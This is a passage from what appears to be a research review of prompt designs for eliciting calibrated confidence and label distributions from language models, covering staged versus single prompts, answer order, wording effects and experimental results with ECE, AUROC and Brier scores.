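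The chain's clear advantage was in the last step. On MedQA, GPT-4o calculated an expected value in 0.3% of its replies to the single prompt and in 92.4% of its replies in the chain. A separate turn might also help with the last step of the staged prompt, which is its hardest. But Wu and colleagues asked the model to apply a scoring rule, which is a different task from stating a full distribution.

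They also ran a prompt that explained the scoring without listing steps. It averaged −0.57, −0.36 and −3.47 on the three datasets, nearly the same as the single prompt that listed the steps. This comparison is the most direct evidence so far on whether listing steps in one prompt helps. There was no consistent benefit, even though the model was free to write out each step.

Two early reasoning models did no better with the list of steps. On GPQA, o3-mini scored −1.74 without the list, −1.94 with it and −0.52 in the chain. DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.41, −1.68 and −0.23 in the same three conditions. Newer reasoning models may no longer need the chain, but Wu and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that a list of steps would help them.

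Besides using separate calls, Wu and colleagues passed only the letter of the chosen answer to the confidence step, without the reasoning that led to it. When they included the reasoning, ECE on MMLU went up, and the final score was worse in 10 of 12 comparisons. Part of any benefit from separate calls may therefore come from removing text that makes the answer look convincing.

*ReferFlow* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a visual task, in which models locate a series of regions in an image. Models were less accurate when they received all the steps at once than when they received one per turn, and by one measure the gap widened as the series got longer. If the same holds for text classification, splitting a three-step prompt into separate turns would improve accuracy relatively little.

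The benefit appears much larger in *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling*, by Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues (2026). They tested Google's open Gemma 3 models on questions about telecommunications and report that a separate confidence step cut ECE by up to 88%. But that step also had the model list its assumptions and check its logic, and they averaged the scores from several runs, so any of these changes could account for the improvement. The 88% figure also starts from an ECE of 0.800, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. They report that the model rated essentially all its answers 4 or 5 out of 5 and got 69% of the questions behind the 88% figure right, which would limit the ECE to about 0.5. In their largest test, with 10,000 questions, ECE fell less, from 0.314 to 0.244.

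### What a separate turn carries with it

In a dialogue, the stated probabilities are affected by whether an answer appears in the model's turn or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers in either position. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and ECE was higher by a similar amount. Two designs with the same three requests could therefore give very different numbers, depending on whether the label stays in the model's earlier reply or the user quotes it back.

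By contrast, the model's confidence hardly depends on whether it has just produced the label or the software has pasted it in. Kim and Kang put a model's own answer back after the word "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. Average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any of their 20 pairings of model and dataset. The equations above predict this, since they include the label's text but not where it came from.

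The history of a conversation affects some models' confidence. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared successive turns of one conversation with independent repetitions of a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence changed differently under the two conditions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant difference.

A follow-up turn can also prompt the model to change its answer. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeatedly asking "Are you sure?" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on mathematics questions from 31.6% to 26.8% at the worst turn, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 41.4% to 36.4%. Both are small, older models, but it is still safer to ask for "the probability that the label is correct" than to ask whether the model is sure, because a request for confidence can sound like the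 same challenge.

A better-known result on multi-turn conversations is less relevant to staged classification, where the model has the whole message and all the labels from the first turn. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a fall in performance from 90% to 65% when researchers split a complete prompt into several underspecified ones, so that the model had to start work without information it needed.

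### The order of written fields

If the model writes several fields, their order determines which can influence the others. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gives the example of a user who wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a short prompt to go through the situation, task, action and result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials. Jo then put the same four steps into an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

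Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to state its conclusion first. In one reply it wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash, but too late to change its answer. But the two prompts differed in many other ways and Jo tested only one question, so answering first may not fully explain the failures.

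Writing the answer first can also be better. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that chooses among statements about an image. Moving the answer ahead of the justification cut an error measure from 0.092 to 0.050 on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.142 to 0.082 on a 3-billion-parameter one. The paper's explanation is that reasoning about a wrong option could bias the model towards it. In a test on another model, 3.2% of the replies that began with reasoning ended before reaching an answer, but excluding them barely changed the error rate.

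*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) likewise found that replies were harder for software to read when the explanation came first, unless the models had received extra training on the task. The open model LLaVA was also much more sensitive to the order than the model it was compared with. All these results concern an answer and an explanation, and the staged prompt has no explanation, so the results don't show whether a bare label should come before or after a distribution.

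A user who wants a particular order also has to make sure the model follows it. The order of fields has no meaning in JSON, so a reply with the confidence before the label is still valid. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) names the confidence field "3_Confidence", using the number to make the model write its judgement and justification first.

### A test that would isolate the ordering

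None of these comparisons covers a full distribution over a fixed set of labels. Running six versions of the request on the same items would separate the possible effects. The control prompt in the table is a direct request padded to the length of the staged prompt with neutral text, such as a longer description of the dataset.

| Version | What the model writes | Compare with | Effect isolated |
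|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | full distribution | | |
| Control prompt | full distribution | direct request | length of the prompt |
| Staged, last step only | full distribution | control prompt | naming the steps |
| Staged, all steps written | label, confidence, full distribution | staged, last step only | writing the steps |
| Reversed, all steps written | full distribution, confidence, label | staged, all steps written | order |
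| Separate turns | the same three answers, one per turn | staged, all steps written | turns |

If the benefit comes from writing the steps out, the version with all steps written should beat both the reversed version and the one that outputs only the last step. The last-step-only version should also do no better than the control prompt. If it does beat the control prompt on a model without hidden reasoning, then naming the steps helps even when the model doesn't write them all out. If the test is repeated with reasoning turned on, and the model works through the steps in its reasoning anyway, the differences between versions should disappear.

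The control prompt is necessary because changes that seem neutral can have large effects. Lin found that putting identical definitions in a JSON block instead of prose lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 91.3% to 78.8%. Kim and Kang found that telling the model to give only a short answer changed their comparison of stated and token probabilities far more than moving the word "Answer:" did. Testing several wordings of each version, as Wu and colleagues did, would guard against a result that depends on one phrase.

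The evaluator should decide in advance how to score unusable replies. If the evaluator drops them, a version that produces them mostly on difficult messages will look more accurate than it is. Kapoor and colleagues assigned a probability of 0.5 when their software couldn't read one. For a full distribution, the equivalent would be to count the label as wrong and give every label the same probability. The evaluator should also report how many replies were usable on the first attempt.

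### How many items the test needs

When two prompts classify the same items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right can reveal a difference in accuracy. McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, uses just those items. If the prompts disagree in correctness on a share $\pi$ of items and their accuracies differ by $\delta$, the number of items needed is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,(\pi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

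For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose the prompts disagree on 6% of items and one is 2 points more accurate. It is then right where the other is wrong on 4% of items, and the reverse happens on 2%. The formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.06 - 0.0004)}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}170$$

In a test of that size, the better prompt would be right in about 47 of the disagreements and wrong in about 23. Giving each prompt its own set of items would require far more items, about 9,700 per prompt at an accuracy of around 55%, which is roughly the models' accuracy on the Emotion dataset.

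The number of items needed depends heavily on the disagreement rate, which nobody has reported for staged prompts. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a rough guide from a different task, turning customers' orders into JSON with and without an enforced schema. The strongest model's accuracy was 81.3% with the schema and 83.0% without it, and the 95% interval for the schema's effect ran from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 1.7. The published figures fit a test of 300 orders with a disagreement rate of about 10%. At that rate, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,950 items.

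The Emotion test set, with 2,000 messages, would be just large enough, and Amazon Massive, with about 2,970 requests, would leave some margin. Detecting a 1-point difference at 6% disagreement would take about 4,700 items, and only IMDB among Wang and colleagues' three datasets has that many. Making all five comparisons in the table increases the chance of a false alarm. Testing each at the 1% level would correct for this, but would raise the number of items needed from 1,170 to about 1,740.

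Calibration needs its own sample-size calculation. The Brier score is an average over items, so the evaluator can compare two prompts item by item. If the differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting an average difference of $\delta$ takes about $7.85\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ items. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 3,140 items. This formula doesn't apply to ECE, which isn't an average of separate item scores. Kim and Kang instead repeatedly sampled their items with replacement and recalculated the difference each time to see how much it varied.

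## The confidence step: when and how it is asked

In the second line of the staged prompt, the user asks for a confidence in "this prediction", which presumes that the model has already made one. The user could also ask for the confidence first and the answer second, but would then be asking for a different probability.

### Two probabilities

Before the answer, confidence estimates whether the model will get the question right. After the answer, it estimates whether that particular answer is right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two as conditional probabilities. With $x$ for the question, $h$ for the model's reasoning and $a$ for its answer, they are

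$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x) \qquad\quad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x, h, a)$$

The first covers every reply the model might give, so it is an average of the second over those replies:

$$p_{\text{before}} = \sum_{h,\,a} p(h, a \mid x)\; P(\text{correct} \mid x, h, a)$$

In the earlier example, a model labels an ambiguous message "sadness" 55% of the time and "love" 45% of the time. Suppose sadness is the right label for 60% of such messages and love for the other 40%. Before the model answers, its chance of being right is $0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.51$. After it answers, the chance is 0.6 if it wrote "sadness" and 0.4 if it wrote "love". A confidence of 0.51 would therefore be perfectly calibrated before the answer but 0.11 too high after the answer "love".

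A model has to work out an answer before it can judge it, so confidence stated before the answer may be less accurate than confidence stated after it. In principle, the two could be equally accurate at a sampling temperature of 0, because the model then gives nearly the same reply every time and the question almost determines whether that reply will be right.

The staged prompt asks for the "after" probability. But a model without hidden reasoning never writes the label down, so it has to estimate this probability from the message alone, as it would before answering. A full distribution avoids the problem because each entry gives the probability of a named label. In the example, it would be 0.6 for sadness and 0.4 for love, whichever label the model would have picked.

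Finlay and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained two models to write one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. During training, each model attempted every problem several times. For each confidence, it earned a reward of 1 minus the squared distance between that confidence and a target. If a model got 6 of 8 attempts right, the target for the earlier confidence was 0.75 on all eight, while the target for the later one was 1 on the right attempts and 0 on the wrong ones. On mathematics problems, training both confidences cut the smaller model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best method that trained only one, and its accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best.

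Finlay and colleagues argue that the confidence given before the answer and the one given after it need different kinds of target. The case is stronger for the later confidence. A model given only the question minimises its expected squared error by stating its success rate on that question, even if the targets are 1s and 0s for individual answers, so averaging those targets mainly removes noise. Training the later confidence on the success rate would do more harm, because it would reward the model for giving the same confidence whatever answer it had just written.

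### What answering first adds

Those results come from training. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence using prompts alone. The model first estimated its chance of solving a problem, with instructions not to solve it. It then received the problem again, answered it, and finally estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Kale ran this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, with 1,800 questions in each of three domains. The table gives the figures for confidence before and after the answer, in that order, separated by a slash.

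| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | facts | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.57 / 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | logic | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | mathematics | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | facts | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | logic | 0.34 / 0.27 | 0.77 / 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | mathematics | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.50 / 0.79 |
| Five open models, average | facts | 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.61 / 0.66 |
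| Five open models, average | logic | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| Five open models, average | mathematics | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.62 |

Confidence estimates were usually slightly better when the model answered first. Counting the open models separately, ECE was lower after the answer in 19 of the 21 model-domain pairs, and AUROC was higher in 20. Most of the confidences given after the answer were still badly calibrated.

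Kale reports that the gain was largest in mathematics, where working through a problem should reveal the most, but this holds mainly for Claude. Claude's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.79, while GPT-5.4's rose by only 0.03. The open models gained slightly more on factual questions than on mathematics, by both measures.

The two prompts also differed in wording. The earlier one told the model to think briefly about the complexity of the problem, the number of steps and the ways it might fail. The later one only asked for a probability. Some of the difference in the results may therefore come from the wording rather than the timing.

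A second paper, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), tested the same two commercial models in English and in Marathi, an Indian language with far less text online. Its English results are not independent confirmation of the first paper's, because 22 of their 24 ECE and AUROC figures match to two decimals. They match even though the first paper describes its mathematics questions as school and competition problems, and the second describes them as problems from an online mathematics forum.

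One of the two mismatches reverses a result. In the first paper, Claude's ECE on logic fell from 0.34 to 0.27 after it answered, but in the second it rose from 0.341 to 0.472. Claude's Brier score also rose in the second paper, from 0.316 to 0.456, which is consistent with the rise in ECE, and its AUROC fell in both papers. Claude's confidence estimates on logic puzzles therefore probably got worse after it answered. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty.

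The output limit is another complication because it may exaggerate the benefit of answering first. In the second paper's tests, Kale capped replies at 450 tokens, which is short for a worked solution to a hard mathematics problem. A solution that stopped halfway would be wrong and visibly unfinished, so a model could easily give it a low confidence afterwards. Kale doesn't report how many replies hit the limit.

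Translating the questions into Marathi changed ECE by at most 0.051. ECE changed more with 201 new questions that native speakers wrote from local news. On these, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.421 and Claude 0.378 when they gave their confidence before answering, and 0.287 and 0.255 when they gave it afterward. Answering first barely changed ECE on English trivia, so it seems to help more when the model has little information about the subject. This comparison is rough because the local questions also differed in other ways and the graders could give partial credit.

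Asking for the confidence before the answer makes sense when the user might not need the answer, for example when software uses the confidence to decide whether to send the question to a stronger model. Kale estimates that asking afterwards costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much, because the model must also produce the answer. In classification, the user needs the label anyway, so asking for the confidence afterwards adds little to the cost.

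Some of the information a model appears to gain by answering is already present in its internal activity before it answers. Kale trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to predict whether the open models' answers would be right. Probes using activity from before the answer had AUROCs of 0.70 on facts, 0.63 on logic and 0.63 on mathematics, all slightly higher than those of the confidences the same models stated after answering. Kale then trained a second set of predictors to use the activity before the answer to predict what a probe would conclude after it. This raised the AUROCs to 0.73, 0.70 and 0.65.

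The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on about 1,000 questions with known answers and the prompts included no such examples. Probes also need access to the model's internals, so they can't replace stated confidence on a commercial service.

### Confidence in the model's own answer

Seeing an answer may help, but a model tends to rate an answer more highly if the conversation presents it as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an average gap of 18 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, ranging from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. The gap was smaller on the other tests, as the table shows. Each figure is the result with the answer in the model's turn minus the result with it in the user's turn.

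| Model and questions | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU with four options | +0.181 | +0.179 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | +0.165 | +0.148 |
| Six open models, GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.101 | +0.080 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.080 | +0.063 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU with four options | +0.112 | +0.087 |

The prompt's wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn to "the answer" when it was in the user's turn. On the multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the model's turn in separate runs. Three of the four were wrong, and the model might never have chosen them. The 18-point gap therefore measures how much a model favors an answer attributed to it, which may differ from how much it favors an answer it chose.

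When the model rates each option separately, its confidences don't form a probability distribution. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Instead, their average total was 198% to 315% with the options in the model's turn and 135% to 243% with them in the user's turn, depending on how the researchers asked.

These results are compatible with Kale's, because Kale compared having an answer with having none, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two ways of presenting an answer. A user could try to get both benefits by asking for the label in one call, then starting a new conversation, showing the model the message with a proposed label, and asking for the probability that the label is correct.

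Moving the answer to the user's turn would mostly lower the confidences, which improves calibration only if they were too high. Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident on film reviews in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, so the same change could have worsened its calibration there. The change may also do little to help a user tell right labels from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't report AUROC, but they found much the same increase in confidence for right and wrong answers.

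### Inside the model

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence. They worked mainly with two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30) just before it wrote the confidence. They then took wrong answers the model had given with high confidence, replaced them with the right answers, and traced which internal components responded.

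The preference for high numbers was concentrated in a small part of each model, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 internal connections eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Mostly the same components were involved across three sets of questions, which suggests that they are part of how the model states confidence in general.

A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B is more relevant to the staged prompt. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced such answers in four ways and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers changed.

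| Replacement | Example | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The preference fell by about the same amount for every replacement of the model's answer, including the right answer and "board game", which isn't an occupation. These components therefore seem to respond to whether the model came up with the answer itself, and hardly at all to whether the answer is true.

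Zhao and colleagues found the components using only cases in which the right answer had sharply lowered the model's confidence. Different components were responsible in cases where the right answer had raised it. So the experiment explains one kind of overconfidence in very small models, but doesn't show that models never recognise a right answer.

The researchers also reduced overconfidence by weakening ten of the components. On one set of questions, the best setting for Qwen cut ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and a different setting cut Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. But Llama's Brier score was 0.161 at the setting with the lowest ECE and improved to 0.146 at a gentler setting, where ECE was 0.063. The stronger setting probably removed some useful differences between answers along with the overconfidence.

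### Whether confidence follows the answer

If a model's confidence after answering doesn't take the answer into account, it is the same as the "before" probability. Such a confidence can still score well. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated questions whose chances of being answered correctly were spread evenly between 0 and 1. An estimator that was given each question's chance, but not the answer, had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. That AUROC is better than any in Kale's table, so good results on all three measures don't show that a model's confidence takes the answer into account.

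To test this directly, Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from 11 models and grouped them by meaning. They measured sensitivity, the difference between confidence in the largest group and confidence in the smallest, minus the variation within the largest group. The sensitivity of stated confidence was 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on questions about little-known facts. This means a model that gave two conflicting answers to the same question usually stated almost the same confidence in both.

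Questions on which all ten answers agree could pull those averages down. But on the same questions, asking the model whether an answer is true and reading the token probability of "True" scored higher, at 0.18 and 0.25. So at least some information about individual answers was available, and the stated numbers mostly didn't reflect it.

A confidence that tracks only the difficulty of each message may be good enough for a user who wants to set one threshold across many messages. It is less useful for choosing between labels. If a model would give 0.8 to either "sadness" or "love", depending on which it happened to write, the user can't use that number to choose between them.

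### Five strategies from 2023

Researchers tried to make models examine their answers more critically long before these results. The five prompts that Xiong and colleagues compared differ mainly in what the model's context contains when it states its confidence.

| Strategy | What comes before the confidence |
|---|---|
| Plain request | the answer |
| Chain of thought | step-by-step reasoning and the answer |
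| Self-probing | the question and a "possible answer", shown in a new conversation, and a short analysis |
| Multi-step | several reasoning steps, each with its own confidence |
| Top-k | for each of several guesses, the guess itself |

No strategy was consistently best, but self-probing improved most consistently on the plain request on GPT-4, while the top-k prompt did best on GPT-3.5. The self-probing result fits the later finding about a model's own answers. Xiong and colleagues reasoned that people find errors more easily in other people's work, and their prompt presents the answer as if it could have come from anyone.

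A low ECE can be misleading, as GPT-4's result on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, shows. Its ECE was 0.31 with the plain request and 0.064 with chain of thought. With chain of thought, GPT-4 stated 100% for every answer and got 93.6% right, and the ECE is the difference between the two. The AUROC would be 0.5, since every answer had the same confidence.

The reasoning improved the answers, but the confidence did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at all. Xiong and colleagues found more generally that chain of thought narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy largely by raising accuracy, while most confidences stayed between 80% and 100%.

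Comparing several answers worked better than any single request for a confidence. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.564 across five datasets. When Xiong and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the confidence, the average rose to 0.730. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.548 to 0.927. This method takes five calls instead of one. The models are from 2023, so the size of the benefit may be quite different today.

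### The wording of the question

Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of wordings, trying 17 prompts on 10 sets of questions with 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, benefited most from simply being asked for the probability that the answer is correct instead of a confidence score. Elaborate prompts, such as those that included worked examples or asked for several ranked guesses, made these models' confidences much less reliable.

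Larger models, including GPT-4o, showed the opposite pattern and did best with a prompt that combined the probability wording with five examples, a request for a "best guess" and a reminder to consider the difficulty of the task and gaps in their knowledge. With this prompt, their average ECE was about 0.07. Across all prompts, models with at least 70 billion parameters had an ECE of around 0.1.

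It is unclear how much the word "probability" itself helped. In the simplest pair of prompts, the range also changed from 0–100% to 0–1, and the reply template said "Probability" instead of "Confidence". Any of these changes could have contributed. The combined prompt for large models changed even more at once, so the results don't show which parts of it were needed.

Examples also carry a risk, because a model may copy their confidences instead of estimating its own. Yang and colleagues wrote five examples with confidences of 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%, to cover most of the range. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, often copied one of these numbers. The researchers discarded every reply that repeated a confidence from the examples, although some may have been genuine estimates, and left this model out of their main analysis.

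Yang and colleagues also help explain why Tian's and Xiong's 2023 studies disagreed about how good stated confidence is. They ran both studies' basic prompts on the same models and questions, and Tian's gave better calibrated numbers, particularly on large models. The prompts differ in wording and in scale, which runs from 0.0 to 1.0 in Tian's and from 0 to 100% in Xiong's.

The staged prompt's "confidence score (between 0 and 1.0)" is closer to the wording that did worse on small models. Replacing it with "the probability that this label is correct" is a simple change that would make clear what the score means. Its effect, if any, on a current model's scores is unknown, because the newest model Yang and colleagues tested was GPT-4o mini.

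A model can also express confidence in words such as "high" or "very low", which the evaluator converts to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested seven such phrases as well as percentages. In the normal chat format, the average ECE of their six open models was 0.50 with the phrases and 0.61 with percentages, and the phrases gave a lower ECE on five of the six. Part of the difference may come from the conversion, since the researchers decided that "high" meant 0.83 and "somewhat high" meant 0.67. Models also favoured their own answers more with the phrases, by 27 points on average compared with 18 for percentages.

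Small changes to the wording of the confidence question can matter inside the model too. Zhao and colleagues tried three alternatives to their original question on Qwen2.5-3B. When they replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one, its preference for high numbers fell by 10.63 with "How certain are you that it is correct?" but by only 3.35 with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?", although both questions ask for the same probability.

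By contrast, Xia and colleagues report that stated confidence is very robust to changes in the prompt. They define robustness as

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}_i$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of the confidences for question $i$ across ten versions of the prompt, counting only the versions that led to the same answer. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on the science questions and 0.98 on the little-known facts. The typical variation was therefore only one or two percentage points.

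But the ten versions varied the request for the answer, for example "answer the question" or "provide an answer to the question", and not the request for confidence, so the result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues. A model can also score high on robustness without being well calibrated. A model that always stated 0.9 would score a perfect 1. On the little-known facts, stated confidence scored 0.98 for robustness but had an ECE of 0.61.

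## From one confidence to a full distribution

A model that states only a confidence can write 0.95 without considering any other answer. In a full distribution over $K$ labels, the chosen label gets whatever the others leave:

$$p_1 = 1 - \sum_{k=2}^{K} p_k$$

The probabilities in a full distribution must sum to 1, so a model that gives love 0.15 and fear 0.10 can give sadness at most 0.75. This constraint could reduce overconfidence, but only if the model can name plausible alternatives and lowers its top probability to make room for them. It could instead give its top label 0.95 and divide the remaining 0.05 among the others.

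### Several guesses

The top-k prompt, which asks for the $k$ best guesses with a probability for each, was an early attempt to make models consider alternative answers. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where experiments had found that people are less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. They tried one, two and four guesses on five models, all now outdated. The table gives the ECE for each number of guesses, in that order.

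| Model | SciQ (science exams) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.234 / 0.132 / 0.065 | 0.068 / 0.050 / 0.054 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 / 0.140 / 0.056 | 0.024 / 0.025 / 0.041 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 / 0.207 / 0.151 | 0.049 / 0.046 / 0.075 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 / 0.134 / 0.048 | 0.072 / 0.049 / 0.072 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.196 / 0.153 / 0.105 | 0.071 / 0.060 / 0.069 |

On SciQ, every model was better calibrated when it gave more guesses. On TriviaQA, where the models were already fairly well calibrated, all five were worse calibrated with four guesses than with two, and GPT-4 and Claude 1 were also worse with four than with one.

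Much of the gain on SciQ came from lower confidence overall, which temperature scaling can also provide. After scaling, GPT-4's ECE was 0.084 with one guess and 0.059 with four, while Claude 2's was 0.054 with one and 0.052 with four. Extra guesses also did not reliably help to pick out the right answers. Tian and colleagues measured accuracy among the most confident answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Going from one guess to four raised this average from 0.744 to 0.763 for gpt-3.5-turbo but lowered it from 0.776 to 0.711 for Claude 2.

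The top-k prompt also has a flaw. It asks for the probability that each guess is correct but doesn't mention the total, which should be at most 1 if only one guess can be right. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) includes a reply that gives 0.95 to the first guess and 0.35 to the second. These add up to 1.30, and dividing both by that total would reduce the 0.95 to 0.73.

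### Asking for a total of 1

Wang, Ma and Liu compared three prompts in a paper that has also appeared as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. One asks for an answer and a confidence, one for the two best guesses with a probability for each, and one for a full distribution. All three tell the model to reason step by step and then give its answer in JSON.

For open questions, which come without a list of options, the distribution prompt lets the model propose fewer than five answers. The model must always add "None of the above" to cover the probability of every answer it didn't list, and the probabilities must sum to 1.0. For multiple-choice questions, the model gives each option a probability.

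Three of the five datasets are multiple-choice: MedQA (medical exams), the harder MedXpertQA, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The other two are open-ended. HotpotQA has questions that require several facts, and MedCaseReasoning asks for diagnoses. Wang, Ma and Liu kept only the 644 diagnostic cases that GPT-5 could solve. The table shows the average results for each type of dataset, first for a single confidence, then for two guesses, and then for a full distribution.

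| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple-choice | 72.0% / 71.3% / 71.4% | 0.263 / 0.178 / 0.136 | 0.648 / 0.734 / 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 67.2% / 64.8% / 66.9% | 0.277 / 0.186 / 0.100 | 0.679 / 0.705 / 0.718 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice | 53.5% / 54.5% / 54.5% | 0.425 / 0.393 / 0.202 | 0.658 / 0.655 / 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 30.3% / 31.0% / 32.4% | 0.630 / 0.570 / 0.331 | 0.645 / 0.640 / 0.681 |
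| GPT-5-mini, all five | 71.9% / 71.3% / 70.9% | 0.154 / 0.143 / 0.104 | 0.760 / 0.768 / 0.778 |

Asking for a full distribution instead of one confidence roughly halved ECE for GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen3-4B, with little effect on accuracy. For GPT-5-mini, which reasons before replying, ECE fell less and accuracy dropped by one point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini answered at most 1,000 questions from each dataset, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

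GPT-4.1 also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although two guesses gave most of that gain on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-4B's AUROC hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, so its improvement there came mostly from lower confidence overall. On MedXpertQA, it answered about one question in six correctly, and its average confidence fell from roughly 0.97 to 0.64, which was still far too high.

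If a full distribution mainly lowers confidence, it should worsen calibration where confidence is already about right. This happened on MedQA, the easiest of the datasets, where four of the six models without a built-in reasoning stage had a higher ECE with the full distribution than with a single confidence. ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.096 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.043 to 0.148 for Baichuan-M2, a medical model. On MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA, all six models had a lower ECE with the full distribution.

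With the distribution prompt, GPT-4.1's ECE on the diagnostic cases fell from 0.263 to 0.030, but its Brier score was 0.211. If the model had always stated 0.655, its accuracy on those cases, it would have scored 0.226. The prompt thus got the average confidence right, but the individual numbers were only slightly more useful than a constant.

These scores use only the probability of the top answer. For Qwen3-4B, Wang, Ma and Liu also report the multi-class Brier score: 0.387 on MedQA, 0.452 on MMLU-Pro and 1.190 on MedXpertQA. Giving all $K$ options the same probability would score

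$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2 + (K-1)\,\tfrac{1}{K^2} = 1-\tfrac{1}{K}$$

which is always below 1. So on MedXpertQA, a user would have been better off ignoring the model's distribution and treating every option as equally likely.

### Which part of the prompt matters

To find out what caused the improvement, Wang, Ma and Liu removed parts of the distribution prompt. In one version, they dropped the request that the probabilities add up to 1. In another, they also divided the model's numbers by their total. For open questions, they also tried leaving out "None of the above". The table gives the average ECE.

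| Model and questions | Full prompt | No "None of the above" | No request for a total of 1 | No request, divided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice | 0.202 | | 0.391 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple-choice | 0.136 | | 0.223 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.331 | 0.501 | 0.435 | 0.302 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.175 | 0.125 |

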